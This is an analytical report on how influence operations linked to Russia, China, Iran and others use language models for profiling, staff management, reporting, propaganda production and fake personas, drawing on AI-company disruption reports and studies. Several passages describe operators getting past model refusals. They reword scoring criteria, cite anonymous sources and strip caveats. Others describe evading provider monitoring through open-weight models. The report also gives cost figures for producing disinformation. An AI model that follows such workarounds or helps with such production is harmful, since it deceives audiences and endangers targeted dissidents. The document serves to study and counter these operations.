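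The campaign's hashtag, which translates as "right-wing symbiont", reappeared in more idiomatic Japanese in November 2025. A competent language model would probably have caught the original's awkward wording before launch, but almost no one saw the campaign, so the correction can hardly have mattered and better planning might not have helped much.

The campaign was one job within a much larger programme that the user called "cyber special operations". In one draft report, the user claimed that 300 operators in a single province worked on influence operations, and other updates mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. They posted on Chinese networks and on more than 300 foreign platforms.

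The user's updates described 100-odd tactics, under themes such as manipulating narratives, suppressing content and putting psychological pressure on critics. Some went well beyond posting. Operators claimed to have spread a fake obituary and gravestone photos for Jie Lijian, a dissident who is still alive. The user also wrote that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident about their public statements.

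OpenAI matched several of these claims to traces online, some of which show that the teams had been operating for years before the ChatGPT request about Takaichi. The Jie Lijian obituary dates from August 2023. In May 2024, OpenAI exposed a website that published dissidents' personal details, and the user described that website as the teams' work.

The teams used AI, though mostly models from companies other than OpenAI. The user said the teams systematically used AI for monitoring, profiling people, translation, writing and internal documents, chiefly with open-weight models they ran themselves. One monthly report mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. If it is true, OpenAI saw the editing of reports, while the profiling happened on machines that no AI developer could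 observe.

### Researching targets and audiences

At this stage, AI takes over the most labour in research. It replaces the analysts who read posts, sort people into groups and write up their findings, and the translators they would need.

Anthropic describes an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization (MEK), an exiled Iranian opposition group. Its operators scraped more than 500 social media channels and built profiles of people inside Iran, grouped by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. They also used Claude to produce psychological profiles of dozens of individuals from 51,944 archived messages. A person spending ten seconds on each message would need about 144 hours, or three and a half working weeks, just to read them. A small team could have done that, but only by giving up other work.

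AI saves less work when there are only a few people to research. An operation that Anthropic traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists, which any competent human assistant with a search engine could do in a few weeks. The savings are larger for projects like a Turkish company's platform that profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies.

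The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from surveillance rather than influence operations. Anthropic reports that a Chinese unit gathering intelligence on religious affairs once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. An Iranian unit used Claude to search hundreds of thousands of posts and pick 39 opposition accounts to monitor. Influence operators need the same skills to find people to court or harass. However, Anthropic doesn't give the Chinese unit's earlier output or say how accurate the new investigations are, so how much AI helped is unknown.

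A good profile is also useful only if someone acts on it, and Anthropic could not confirm that the Emirati operation's files ever reached the people they were meant for.

### Running the staff: a radio station in Bangui

In Anthropic's case GTG-04001, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used AI to do the work of an office manager. Anthropic removed the account and linked its user to Politology, where they apparently worked as the local media coordinator. Politology began as the influence branch of the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary force, and Anthropic assesses that Russia's foreign intelligence service (SVR) took it over in late 2023. Earlier in 2026, INPACT's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude in the Central African* had described two invoices, for ChatGPT and Claude, belonging to one of Politology's key figures in the country.

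The coordinator's main outlet was Radio Lengo Songo, a local station that Wagner created and funded in 2017. The coordinator chose each topic and supplied the talking points, which were usually pro-Russian and anti-French. Claude turned them into briefings, scripts, graphics and posts that had to seem like the work of a Central African journalist. Some briefings were meant for the president's spokesperson or the director of the Russian House, a cultural centre that also serves as a political hub.

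Claude also did the personnel work. It wrote job descriptions, along with employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". It drew up a marking scheme for staff articles and a procedure for dismissing people after three strikes. The coordinator then had articles scored against the scheme and asked Claude whom to keep or fire. When Claude objected that the scheme gave weight to politics, the coordinator renamed the criteria in neutral terms and carried on scoring.

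The coordinator also did more directly threatening work, continually updating files on opposition politicians and forging documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them, the coordinator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. After Anthropic published the case, a Central African opposition platform called for an investigation, according to Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026).

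Anthropic placed the operation in Category Four of the Breakout Scale because the station broadcast its content daily and local news outlets carried it. That reach came from owning a radio station, which Wagner had arranged years earlier. Claude didn't set the strategy either. Anthropic concluded from the coordinator's reused templates and standing instructions that most of the planning had happened offline. Claude gave the coordinator the output of several assistants without the need to hire or trust them.

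Anthropic says that Claude did the work of a staffed office for three Iranian state-aligned accounts. Their users had it write campaign plans, operating manuals, systems of invented personas, a nine-part portfolio of foreign influence projects for a ministry, and organisational plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. But these users seem to have had offices already. One worked for a cultural organisation with attachés abroad, and another for a "command room" in Mashhad whose content factory drew on dozens of activists. Claude's help to them should therefore be compared with civil servants writing the same manuals more slowly.

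Written instructions can also replace some supervision, such as the briefing a manager would once have had to give each new writer. The Emirati operation kept a master file that gave Claude the same mission in hundreds of separate sessions, and MEK operators shared files of approved sources and banned words. But the MEK operation kept its human hierarchy, in which correctors passed content to managers and a committee approved it.

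### Reporting to superiors and measuring results

Writing reports to superiors is the most routine use of AI in these operations, and one of the best documented. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI named "Dark Clark". Its operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for unnamed superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used AI to make fake material, but this was a minority of their work. The reports covered wage scales and hiring and firing decisions, which helped OpenAI work out that the operators controlled a supposedly independent think tank. Johnson describes the reasoning in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (2026).

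At this stage, AI does clerical work and sometimes translation. It saves a modest amount of labour but carries a risk of exposure that a human clerk wouldn't pose. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI to do less work and that this helped get them caught. By pasting their internal reports into an American company's AI tool, they gave the company a description of their organisation.

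Better-written reports aren't necessarily more accurate. Lautman (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that some of the Dark Clark reports exaggerated successes or took credit for events that the operators had nothing to do with. A superior who relies on such reports may put money into tactics that failed, so AI can hurt the operation even when it helps the employee who writes them.

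The same problem affects measurement. Software can count posts, likes and shares far faster than an employee with a spreadsheet, but an operator still has to know which reactions came from real people. The Malaysian platform's dashboards, built with Claude, showed millions of likes and views for one senior official. The platform's operators could also set how many artificial views each target should receive, so the figures a client saw may have included engagement the platform had faked.

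The Chinese user reported weaker results. In one update, the user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. The figures don't show how many of the shares came from the operation's own accounts, so outside engagement may have been even lower. Still, the unit could tell from them that almost everything it posted had failed. AI could compile such figures every hour, but managers would still have to be willing to change course in response.

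### Polished paperwork or a significant change?

One reading is that AI mostly makes paperwork easier for organisations that already know how to run influence operations. OpenAI has leaned towards this view. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users who fitted AI into their existing ways of working "rather than building new workflows around AI". A year later, OpenAI said that Dark Clark and an Iranian operation "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", although AI made some tasks easier (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

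Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the US Senate intelligence committee, disagrees. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI tools can help foreign actors plan operations, identify audiences and make interference more effective, which he called "a significant evolution in the threat". His statement describes what the tools can do but includes no example. Drozdiak reports that it wasn't clear at the time that foreign actors were using such tactics against the November midterm elections. Warner may have been relying on classified material, which outsiders can't assess.

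The public cases suggest that operators use AI more for paperwork than for choosing their aims. The Chinese user already had six lines of attack, and the coordinator in Bangui had a stock of templates. A lone operator in Kenya had settled all the core messages before using Claude to write tweets in batches of 50. Dark Clark used AI mainly to write to its bosses, and OpenAI rated its reach Category Five, the highest rating it had ever given an operation it disrupted.

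Warner's argument is stronger for audience research. Sorting people by city, politics and arrest record is a large part of targeting, and AI now does it on a scale that few small groups could manage without it. Nobody has shown publicly that these profiles made an operation more persuasive, but compiling them is more than administrative work.

The chatbot logs may also overstate how much of operators' AI use is paperwork. Models refuse some requests for planning help, whereas a request to polish a status report looks innocent. Operators learn this and take the sensitive work elsewhere, as the Chinese user may well have done. The logs of OpenAI and Anthropic would then be full of paperwork even if operators were doing a great deal of planning with AI elsewhere. The Iranian manuals show that models are far from refusing every such request, so refusals can't fully explain the lack of strategic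 planning in the logs. But because of them, that lack is only weak evidence that operators plan without AI.

The reported cases also lean towards large organisations. Politology had more than 60 Russian operatives who recruited journalists, paid local media and worked with politicians, according to leaked documents that Lautman summarises. Such people can't learn much about influence operations from a chatbot. A newcomer with some money and no experience might learn a lot from one, but would be less likely to appear in a report about notable cases.

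An experiment could distinguish between the two readings. Researchers would give experienced campaigners and complete novices the same harmless brief, such as persuading people in a particular town to get a flu vaccination, with the same budget and deadline. A randomly chosen half of each group would plan with a language model, and the rest would have only a search engine and ordinary office software. The researchers would then run the campaigns and count how many of the intended people each one reached and persuaded. If AI only helps with paperwork, the experienced planners who use it should finish sooner but get no better results. If Warner is right, their campaigns should also work better. If only the novices do much better with AI, that would mean it mainly helps new operators get started. No controlled study of this kind appears to be public.

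Leaked records offer an easier test, because some may cover the same organisation before and after it adopted AI. INPACT and its media partners investigated 74 internal Politology documents in February 2026, and in October INPACT's *Breached* (2026) added material from a new hack. With a long enough run of such documents, researchers could compare the number of campaigns per employee, or the days between a news event and an approved plan. If the same staff ran more campaigns of the same kind, that would mean AI had saved them labour. Warner's claim would need further evidence, such as signs that Politology had begun to find audiences it used to miss, and that those audiences responded.

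## Producing text, translations, images and video

Few influence operations write their articles from scratch. They usually take a story published elsewhere, give it a political slant, translate it if necessary, format it for their own site and publish it. In 2020, PeaceData's operators relied on editors, freelancers and a translator for this work. A language model can now do all of it, and some operators have automated the whole process so that it needs hardly any human attention.

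### The production line

The source material is often real news. The Turkish company that profiled Malaysian voters also ran a fake outlet called Malaysia Pulse. Anthropic found that the company automatically collected genuine Malaysian reporting and had Claude rewrite it several times before publishing it under invented bylines. The company also republished articles from Xinhua, Sputnik and other Chinese and Russian state-aligned outlets after removing the source credits.

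Readers don't normally see the instructions that set an article's slant, but the operators of DCWeekly, a Russia-linked site, published some by mistake. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes a stray note from the model describing an article's tone as "critical of the US position backing the war in Ukraine". According to another note, the article favoured Republicans and Donald Trump and showed Democrats and Joe Biden in a bad light.

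Translation often happens in the same step as rewriting. A contractor with links to Russia used Claude to turn material from Telegram channels into articles in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik. With older translation software, an editor would still have had to turn the Spanish text into a news article for that region.

One person in rural Bangladesh automated nearly the whole process without using source stories. Each run of a custom program prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three invented news stories in Bengali and 15 prompts for an image generator. The operator converted the results into audio and video, then used a second script to schedule them on YouTube a month or more ahead. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, which would take about 100 runs to produce.

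Making video takes a few more steps. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that made short news videos for French-speaking Africa. The operators typically gave ChatGPT a long Russian text and asked for a video script. In the most elaborate cases, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a prompt for each one, apparently to use in another company's video generator. ChatGPT then translated the script into French.

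### DCWeekly before and after AI

Unlike these cases, DCWeekly provides a record of the same operators before they adopted AI. The site posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian operation. Wack and colleagues, most of them at Clemson, had already collected nearly every post on the site. They analysed the 22,889 articles that appeared between April and November.

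Researchers date the site's switch to AI to 20 September 2023. Until then, they could trace every article almost word for word to a few other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American outlet, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. From that day the wording was new, although the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched a story published elsewhere on the same day. One of the first new articles carried a disclaimer naming OpenAI's GPT-3.

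After the switch, the operators published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues used the busier part of the earlier period as their baseline. The operators had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so comparing with those months would have exaggerated the rise.

Wack and colleagues also report a wider range of topics. They used a statistical model that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of each mixture:

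H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Here *p* is a topic's share of the article. An article entirely about one topic has an entropy of zero, and an even mixture has the highest possible value. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average measures how much a typical article mixes topics. A site that published 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would still score zero.

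The change of sources is better evidence. Before the switch, the operators copied from a few highly partisan sites that already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards they drew largely on Fox News and on several Russian state outlets, some of whose articles the model translated. Coverage of guns and crime also rose sharply, even after Wack and colleagues allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The researchers can't say whether the operators intended this increase.

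In a test of persuasion, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Articles from both periods raised agreement with their main claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants also found the site equally credible in both periods. These results don't establish whether such shifts last outside a survey.

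Because people wrote the older articles, the result suggests that AI rewriting preserved the quality of the copied text but did not improve it. However, the test used only ten articles from each period, so it could have missed a modest difference.

The model probably raised output by giving DCWeekly's operators more to publish, since they could now take an ordinary news story and add the slant themselves. It can't have saved them much writing, because they had been copying and pasting before. Leaked notes also show that a model scored possible source stories for importance (one about the US tax authority got 75), which may have sped up selection. The rise may also have other causes, since the operators changed their sources at the same time as their method, and Wack and colleagues can't rule out other internal changes.

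AI more than doubled the output of everyday articles, which probably served to make the site look like a working newsroom. Because the articles were rewritten, a reader could no longer expose the site by searching for a sentence. The operation's successes, however, were a dozen or more carefully invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one that claimed President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The study doesn't show that AI produced more of these stories, or better ones.

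### What a usable post costs

Operators who pay writers have more to save. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared two ways of producing short social media posts. In one, a person writes every post. In the other, a model writes drafts and a person approves, lightly edits or rejects them. The second way is cheaper when

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

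Here *w* is the worker's hourly wage and *L* is the number of posts the worker can write in an hour, so *w/L* is the cost of a human-written post. The worker can review drafts α times as fast as writing posts. *IC* is the cost of generating each draft with the model, and *p* is the share of drafts that are usable. Dividing by *p* spreads the cost of rejected drafts over the usable ones.

Because the model's fee is tiny compared with wages, the condition is roughly α > 1/p. If a worker reviews drafts six times as fast as they write, the model is worthwhile when more than about one draft in six is usable. Musser didn't know the true values, so the study drew them at random from plausible ranges 10,000 times. On average, the model became worthwhile once 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, an operator would save about $3 million over ten million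 posts, although the range is wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

These results rest on prices that are now out of date. The wages, $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, come from reports and job advertisements about Russian troll farms between 2014 and 2022. GPT-4 cost $60 per million tokens in 2023 (a token is a word or part of one), or about a quarter of a cent for a 40-token post. The table recalculates one case using the midpoints of Musser's ranges: a wage of $5.47 an hour, 15 posts an hour, and reviewing six times as fast as writing. The 2023 row uses Musser's rough midpoint for the model's fee, one cent a draft. The later rows assume an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, rather than any company's current price.

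| Method | Usable drafts | Cost per post | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes everything | n/a | 36.5 cents | n/a |
| Model drafts at 2023 fee, person reviews | 75% | 9.4 cents | 74% |
| Model drafts at illustrative fee, person reviews | 75% | 8.2 cents | 78% |
| Better model at illustrative fee, person reviews | 95% | 6.4 cents | 82% |
| Model drafts at illustrative fee, nobody reviews | All posted | 0.04 cents | 99.9% |

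Cutting the fee by 96% saves barely more than a cent per post, because nearly all the remaining cost is the reviewer's wage. Better models save a little more. By far the largest remaining saving comes from dropping the reviewer, so cost depends mostly on whether an operator is willing to publish text that nobody has read.

Musser's model has weaknesses besides omitting the cost of distribution. Its estimates of reviewing speed come from studies of programmers, and propagandists may review political posts more slowly. The model also leaves out the quality of the text, which Musser thinks AI could improve, especially for operators who write badly in their audience's language.

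An extension of the model adds the cost of being caught by an AI company that monitors its users. If the company's model were the only one available and 75% of its drafts were usable, the company would have to detect about 4% of them to make the operator return to human writers. If an open-weight model with 70% usable drafts were also available, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of ten million posts, because the operator would switch to the open-weight model if monitoring added more.

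### Who still checks the work

Some operators have plainly stopped having anyone review the text before they publish it. DCWeekly ran articles that still contained the model's notes, which an editor would have deleted. The notes helped Wack and colleagues work out when the operators had adopted AI and what they had asked it for, so saving on wages came with a risk of exposure.

Stop News used ChatGPT to translate into French, a language its operators apparently couldn't proofread. One caption read "ces" where it should have read "ses", although ChatGPT's translation was correct. OpenAI thinks the operators transcribed the caption from the audio and had nobody with enough French to catch the mistake.

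AI reduced the work of writing for Russian state media, but people still decided what the audience would hear. Anthropic removed four accounts whose users supplied material to outlets including Sputnik and RT. In these newsrooms, Claude did the work of a sub-editor in a process that professionals already ran. A state media employee used it to write on-screen captions, short headlines and voiceover scripts from Russian newswires and government sources. In another case linked to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

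*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) reports that a team of 400 at the Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces a week at its height during the 2016 US election. That is only two or three pieces per person a week. Many of the 400 must have been doing other things, such as running the 470 pages, accounts and groups where the pieces appeared, so AI could not necessarily replace all of them.

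### Seventy newsrooms, one account

LKM Company, the French advertising agency, used Claude through a single operator account to produce articles for about 70 invented news sites, a case Anthropic tracks as GTG-54002. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from the work of real journalists. Every prompt specified the same machine-readable layout, with exact length limits and three or four links to other articles on the site, so that software could publish the result directly. The links were meant to raise the sites' search rankings.

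The agency rewrote the same story in opposite ideological directions for different sites and added political angles to stories that had none. It also moved stories into unrelated countries without their original context. Its main targets were the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anthropic concluded that the agency was selling influence to clients, and that one or more of them may have had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda. Anthropic couldn't identify the clients and found no sign that a government was directing the work.

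The 8,913 articles are a modest output for so many sites, averaging about 127 each. DCWeekly's operators published more than twice the 8,913 total on one site in eight months. AI's contribution was variety. A copying operation can fill one site with little effort, but it can't easily produce left-wing and right-wing versions of the same story, or publish in some 20 languages, without many more editors and translators.

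Automation also left traces. On 11 September 2025, the network's sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. All the sites shared a hosting setup, which let Anthropic's investigators tie them to one account. Anthropic placed the network in Category Two of the Breakout Scale.

### Images, cloned voices and video

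The most useful public counts of fake images and video cover Operation Overload, a pro-Russian operation also known as Matryoshka or Storm-1679. Since 2023 its operators have imitated news outlets and public figures, and have emailed their fakes to journalists and fact-checkers, asking them to investigate. They seem to want a real news outlet to mention the fakes, even if it labels them as fake. They may also hope to waste fact-checkers' time.

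Gilbert's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that CheckFirst, a Finnish software company, and Reset Tech, a London non-profit, counted 230 different items from the campaign between July 2023 and June 2024 and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025. The monthly rate more than tripled, from about 19 items to at least 65. The number of videos rose from 150 to 367 over roughly the same periods, and most of the later ones used AI.

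The operators apparently had no special technology. The researchers traced several images, including some that supposedly showed Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris, to Flux AI, a commercial image generator. For videos, the operators often took real footage and replaced the voice. In February 2025, they took a clip of Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, talking about a prize she had won. They used a cloned voice to make her appear to urge Germans to riot and vote for the far-right party AfD. Over the whole second period, the operators used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions, according to CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*.

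Cloning a voice is a clearer case of uplift than writing an article. Propagandists could always copy text or hire a writer, but making a real academic appear to speak new sentences used to require a good impersonator or a lot of audio editing. With consumer tools, operators can now do this routinely, for one victim after another.

This rise in output is harder to attribute to AI than the rise at DCWeekly. The researchers have no single date for when the operators adopted AI, and the second period included national elections in Germany and Poland, which gave the operators more reason to publish. The researchers had also been following the operation for longer by then and may have become better at finding its material.

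The operation's output seems to have kept growing. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026) documented 141 different videos about German state and local elections between 30 June and 28 August 2026. The videos falsely accused 53 politicians of wrongdoing, including murder and corruption. That is about 70 videos a month on German state and local politics alone, compared with 41 to 46 a month for all the operation's targets in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough because different teams made the two counts.

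Even this operation depends on people. The researchers found that AI hadn't written the emails to fact-checkers. There were about 700 emails, and sending each to about 240 recipients would account for the total of up to 170,000 that Gilbert reports. In 2026, the German broadcaster DW noticed that the fakes appeared only on weekdays. Software can post on any day, so this pattern suggests that employees with a normal working week are still involved.

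An operation may also cut back on one kind of content. The people behind Stop News used far fewer AI images in 2025 than in 2024 and moved towards text and short videos. French investigators noted that the drop followed reports by Meta and OpenAI that exposed the operation.

### Can readers tell?

If readers could easily recognise AI text, operators would have to pay for human editing to disguise it. Loth and colleagues tested whether people could recognise it, using 504 participants who made 2,438 judgments about short news texts. Participants used sliders to mark whether each text came from a person or a machine and whether it was real or fake news. The AI texts were in four languages and came from seven language models.

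Participants recognised 58.4% of the AI texts as machine-written, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better at spotting fake news, at 68.1%. People who knew more about fake news were more likely to suspect that a machine had written the text, but they were hardly any more accurate.

The study's 58.4% figure is hard to rely on. Loth and colleagues counted any slider position from the midpoint upwards as "machine", so an undecided participant who chose the exact middle was marked right on every AI text. They also report that participants recognised 44.6% of true AI texts and 58.6% of fake ones, which can average 58.4% only if almost all the AI texts were fake.

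Participants also seem to have read very little human writing. The published counts for six of the seven models add up to 2,355 judgments, which leaves at most 83 for texts written by people. That is too few to show how often readers mistake a journalist's work for a machine's, and a reader who labelled every text machine-written would score very well.

The finding about true stories fits the practice of DCWeekly's operators, who surrounded a few invented stories with a large amount of rewritten real news. If readers are least likely to notice AI when the facts are right, AI is well suited to producing that filler.

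Loth and colleagues arrange their results in their five-stage chain. The first four stages, reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery and exploitation, come from network defence and have meanings close to Bergh's. The last, *post-exploitation*, means avoiding attribution. They place the comparison of language models under weaponization and reading speed under delivery. Participants who answered within 34 seconds judged a text's origin correctly 47.8% of the time, compared with 56.4% for slower participants.

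Loth and colleagues' most striking result falls under exploitation. Participants' accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% in their first ten answers to 60.9% in answers 21 to 30. This could mean that flooding people with content wears down their judgment, which would give operators a reason to value volume for its own sake. But participants gave fewer than five answers on average, so the later figure must come from a small and unusually persistent group. Loth and colleagues call the result exploratory.

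The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models write better, so readers today would probably find AI text at least as hard to recognise. In the DCWeekly survey, readers trusted the site just as much after it switched to AI. Together, these findings suggest that operators run little risk of ordinary readers noticing that a machine wrote the text.

### Cheap or convincing?

Investigators who look at whole operations judge the output less favorably. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine cases in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network analysis company Graphika, and found that AI had increased the speed and volume of production while quality stayed low. Spamouflage used AI presenters whose lips didn't match their words. A Chinese network called Falsos Amigos published AI summaries of articles from the state broadcaster CGTN, written in flowery prose full of emojis, and left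 the CGTN logo on some of the pictures. CopyCop, a Russian network that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes published its AI prompts along with its articles.

Most of the nine operations drew little response from real people. The response to Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels with AI-narrated videos praising China, is harder to judge. The channels collected 120 million views, but some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake.

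Other researchers emphasise that the material can now be much better. In an interview with the Georgetown McCourt School, propaganda researchers Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein argue that AI writes more convincingly for a particular community than the spammy fake accounts of the past did. They also say newer models make images, audio and video that are increasingly hard to identify as fake. A Social Science Research Council summary of the EEAS findings for 2025 describes attacks as more sophisticated and AI-made text, audio and video as routine.

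The two sides partly measure different things. DiResta and Goldstein describe what models can do, while Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe what operators published. An operator can post a flawless AI-written article with the prompt still attached. EEAS judged attacks to be more sophisticated but much of the AI material to be poor. That makes sense if operators have become better at combining formats and languages without taking more care over each item.

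*Cheap Tricks* also compares operations with the much more polished ones that many experts in 2023 feared AI would make possible. The material may look better when compared with the same operators' earlier work. Spamouflage, for example, was already crude before it used AI, so even a stiff AI presenter may be an improvement. The cases also leave out careful operators who were never caught.

Still, the carelessness seems to be a choice, at least for Operation Overload. An operator who wants to keep fact-checkers busy gains more from another 20 videos than from one good one. In September 2026, long after better video generators had become available, the operation released 16 videos of American celebrities attacking Democrats. According to *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms* (Lautman, 2026), they combined real footage with altered audio and a CNN logo, much like the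 Bourdon video a year and a half earlier. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's report on the same operation in Germany is titled *An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026).

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) drew on interviews with people who make or fight propaganda in Taiwan and India. It likewise found that attention to deceptive deepfakes had overshadowed a more common use of AI, which was doing ordinary persuasive work more efficiently. So far, most known operators have used AI to make more material rather than better material. Operators who need quality, such as one trying to win the trust of a few officials, would produce less material and be much harder to find.

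## Fake accounts, false identities and front organisations

An influence operation has to invent or borrow the identities under which it publishes articles, comments and videos. A language model can write a fake reporter's biography, correct grammar and maintain a recognisable style, and an image generator can supply the face. Neither can produce a phone number that receives text messages, an internet connection in the right country, a web domain, a five-year-old account or real followers. Operators have to buy those things, steal them or build them up over time.

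### Faces

Operators began using AI-generated faces for fake accounts early on. ThisPersonDoesNotExist.com, a website that opened in 2019, showed a new photorealistic face each time a visitor refreshed the page. It became the preferred source of pictures for otherwise lifeless accounts, according to *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns*, a study by DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab. Users couldn't choose what kind of person they got, and the pictures had well-known flaws, such as lopsided glasses, melted collars and meaningless backgrounds.

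Newer image generators follow written instructions, so an operator can choose a person's age, clothes and surroundings. More than 100 accounts in an operation probably connected to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm, had generated faces, most of which would look real at a glance. But DFRLab noticed that several accounts showed slightly different versions of the same invented man. It suspects the operators used Midjourney, which makes four pictures at a time, so investigators who find three near-identical faces have reason to look for a fourth account. Accounts promoting the president of the 2023 climate summit in Dubai had pictures of women posing with the same kinds of landmarks and mugs, apparently because someone had reused a prompt. An operator who varied the prompts would be harder to find this way.

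### The price of a phone check

Most platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account, to check that a person with a phone is signing up. To get round this check, vendors keep thousands of SIM cards or virtual numbers, receive the code and pass it to the buyer. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, noted in an earlier study how openly this industry operates.

*Science* published the first systematic study of the prices, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). It introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the daily price of a phone verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The researchers identified 17 vendors and ranked them by web traffic. The index uses four of the ten largest at any one time and keeps others in reserve, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of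 online platforms*. COTSI's *Methodology* explains that a script collects each vendor's price and stock for every combination of country and platform. The average gives more weight to prices with more stock behind them:

average price = (p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here *p* is a price and *n* is the number of verifications on sale at that price. The table shows averages for the year to July 2025.

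| Country or platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Telegram | $0.89 |
| TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| X, Instagram | $0.10 |

Phone numbers cost more in Japan and Australia because SIM cards are expensive there and buyers have to show photo ID. The price depends just as much on the platform. The Jerusalem Post reports that an American number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X.

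WhatsApp and Telegram accounts display a phone number, so an operator posing as a local needs a local number. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, account prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. There was no similar rise on Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country can post about another without anyone noticing. The researchers see this as a sign of demand from influence operations, which is plausible, although scammers and ordinary campaigners may also want more accounts at election time.

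When the researchers used purchased codes to open American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference comes from the type of number, since platforms can recognise many virtual numbers but can't easily tell a vendor's physical SIM card from an ordinary user's. If both vendors charged 26 cents per attempt and gave no refunds, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first and at most 29 cents from the second.

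Even so, 1,000 verifications for X cost about $100, so the phone check can't be what limits most operators. Replacing accounts is cheap too. To keep 300 accounts live on X when each lasts ten days, an operator has to register 30 a day, which costs $3 before labour and network addresses. But none of those accounts will be more than ten days old, and each starts without followers. The index doesn't include prices for older accounts that already have an audience, so it neither confirms nor refutes the view of Kapoor and colleagues that distribution, including keeping up profiles, costs more than writing. Its prices may also be a poor guide to what governments spend, since they often run their own infrastructure.

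When AI makes text cheaper, accounts become a larger share of an operation's costs. If verifying an account costs ten cents and the platform removes it after 20 posts, verification adds half a cent to the cost of each post. That is negligible compared with the 36.5 cents a human-written post costs in the recalculation of Musser's model, but it is about twelve times the cost of an AI-written post that nobody reviews. The Cambridge researchers argue that regulating SIM cards could discourage manipulation, because fake accounts cost more in countries where SIM cards are more expensive.

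### Keeping a persona in character

A persona with a long history has to sound like the same person throughout. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether small models could keep a persona consistent while running on ordinary hardware, where no AI company can see their output. Three of the four were open-weight models that run on a high-end home computer. The fourth, Gemini Nano, comes with Google's Chrome browser.

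Each of the four models played eight personas. A short list of traits set each persona's ideology, communication style and tone, and whether it should agree or disagree. One was far-right, aggressive and sarcastic, for example, and another was moderate, empathetic and motivational. The personas replied to 180 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They replied to each discussion twice, once to the original post and once to the comment that had changed the original poster's mind, which produced 11,520 replies in total.

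A language model then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the persona's style, tone and political stance:

persona fidelity = (style + tone + stance) / 3

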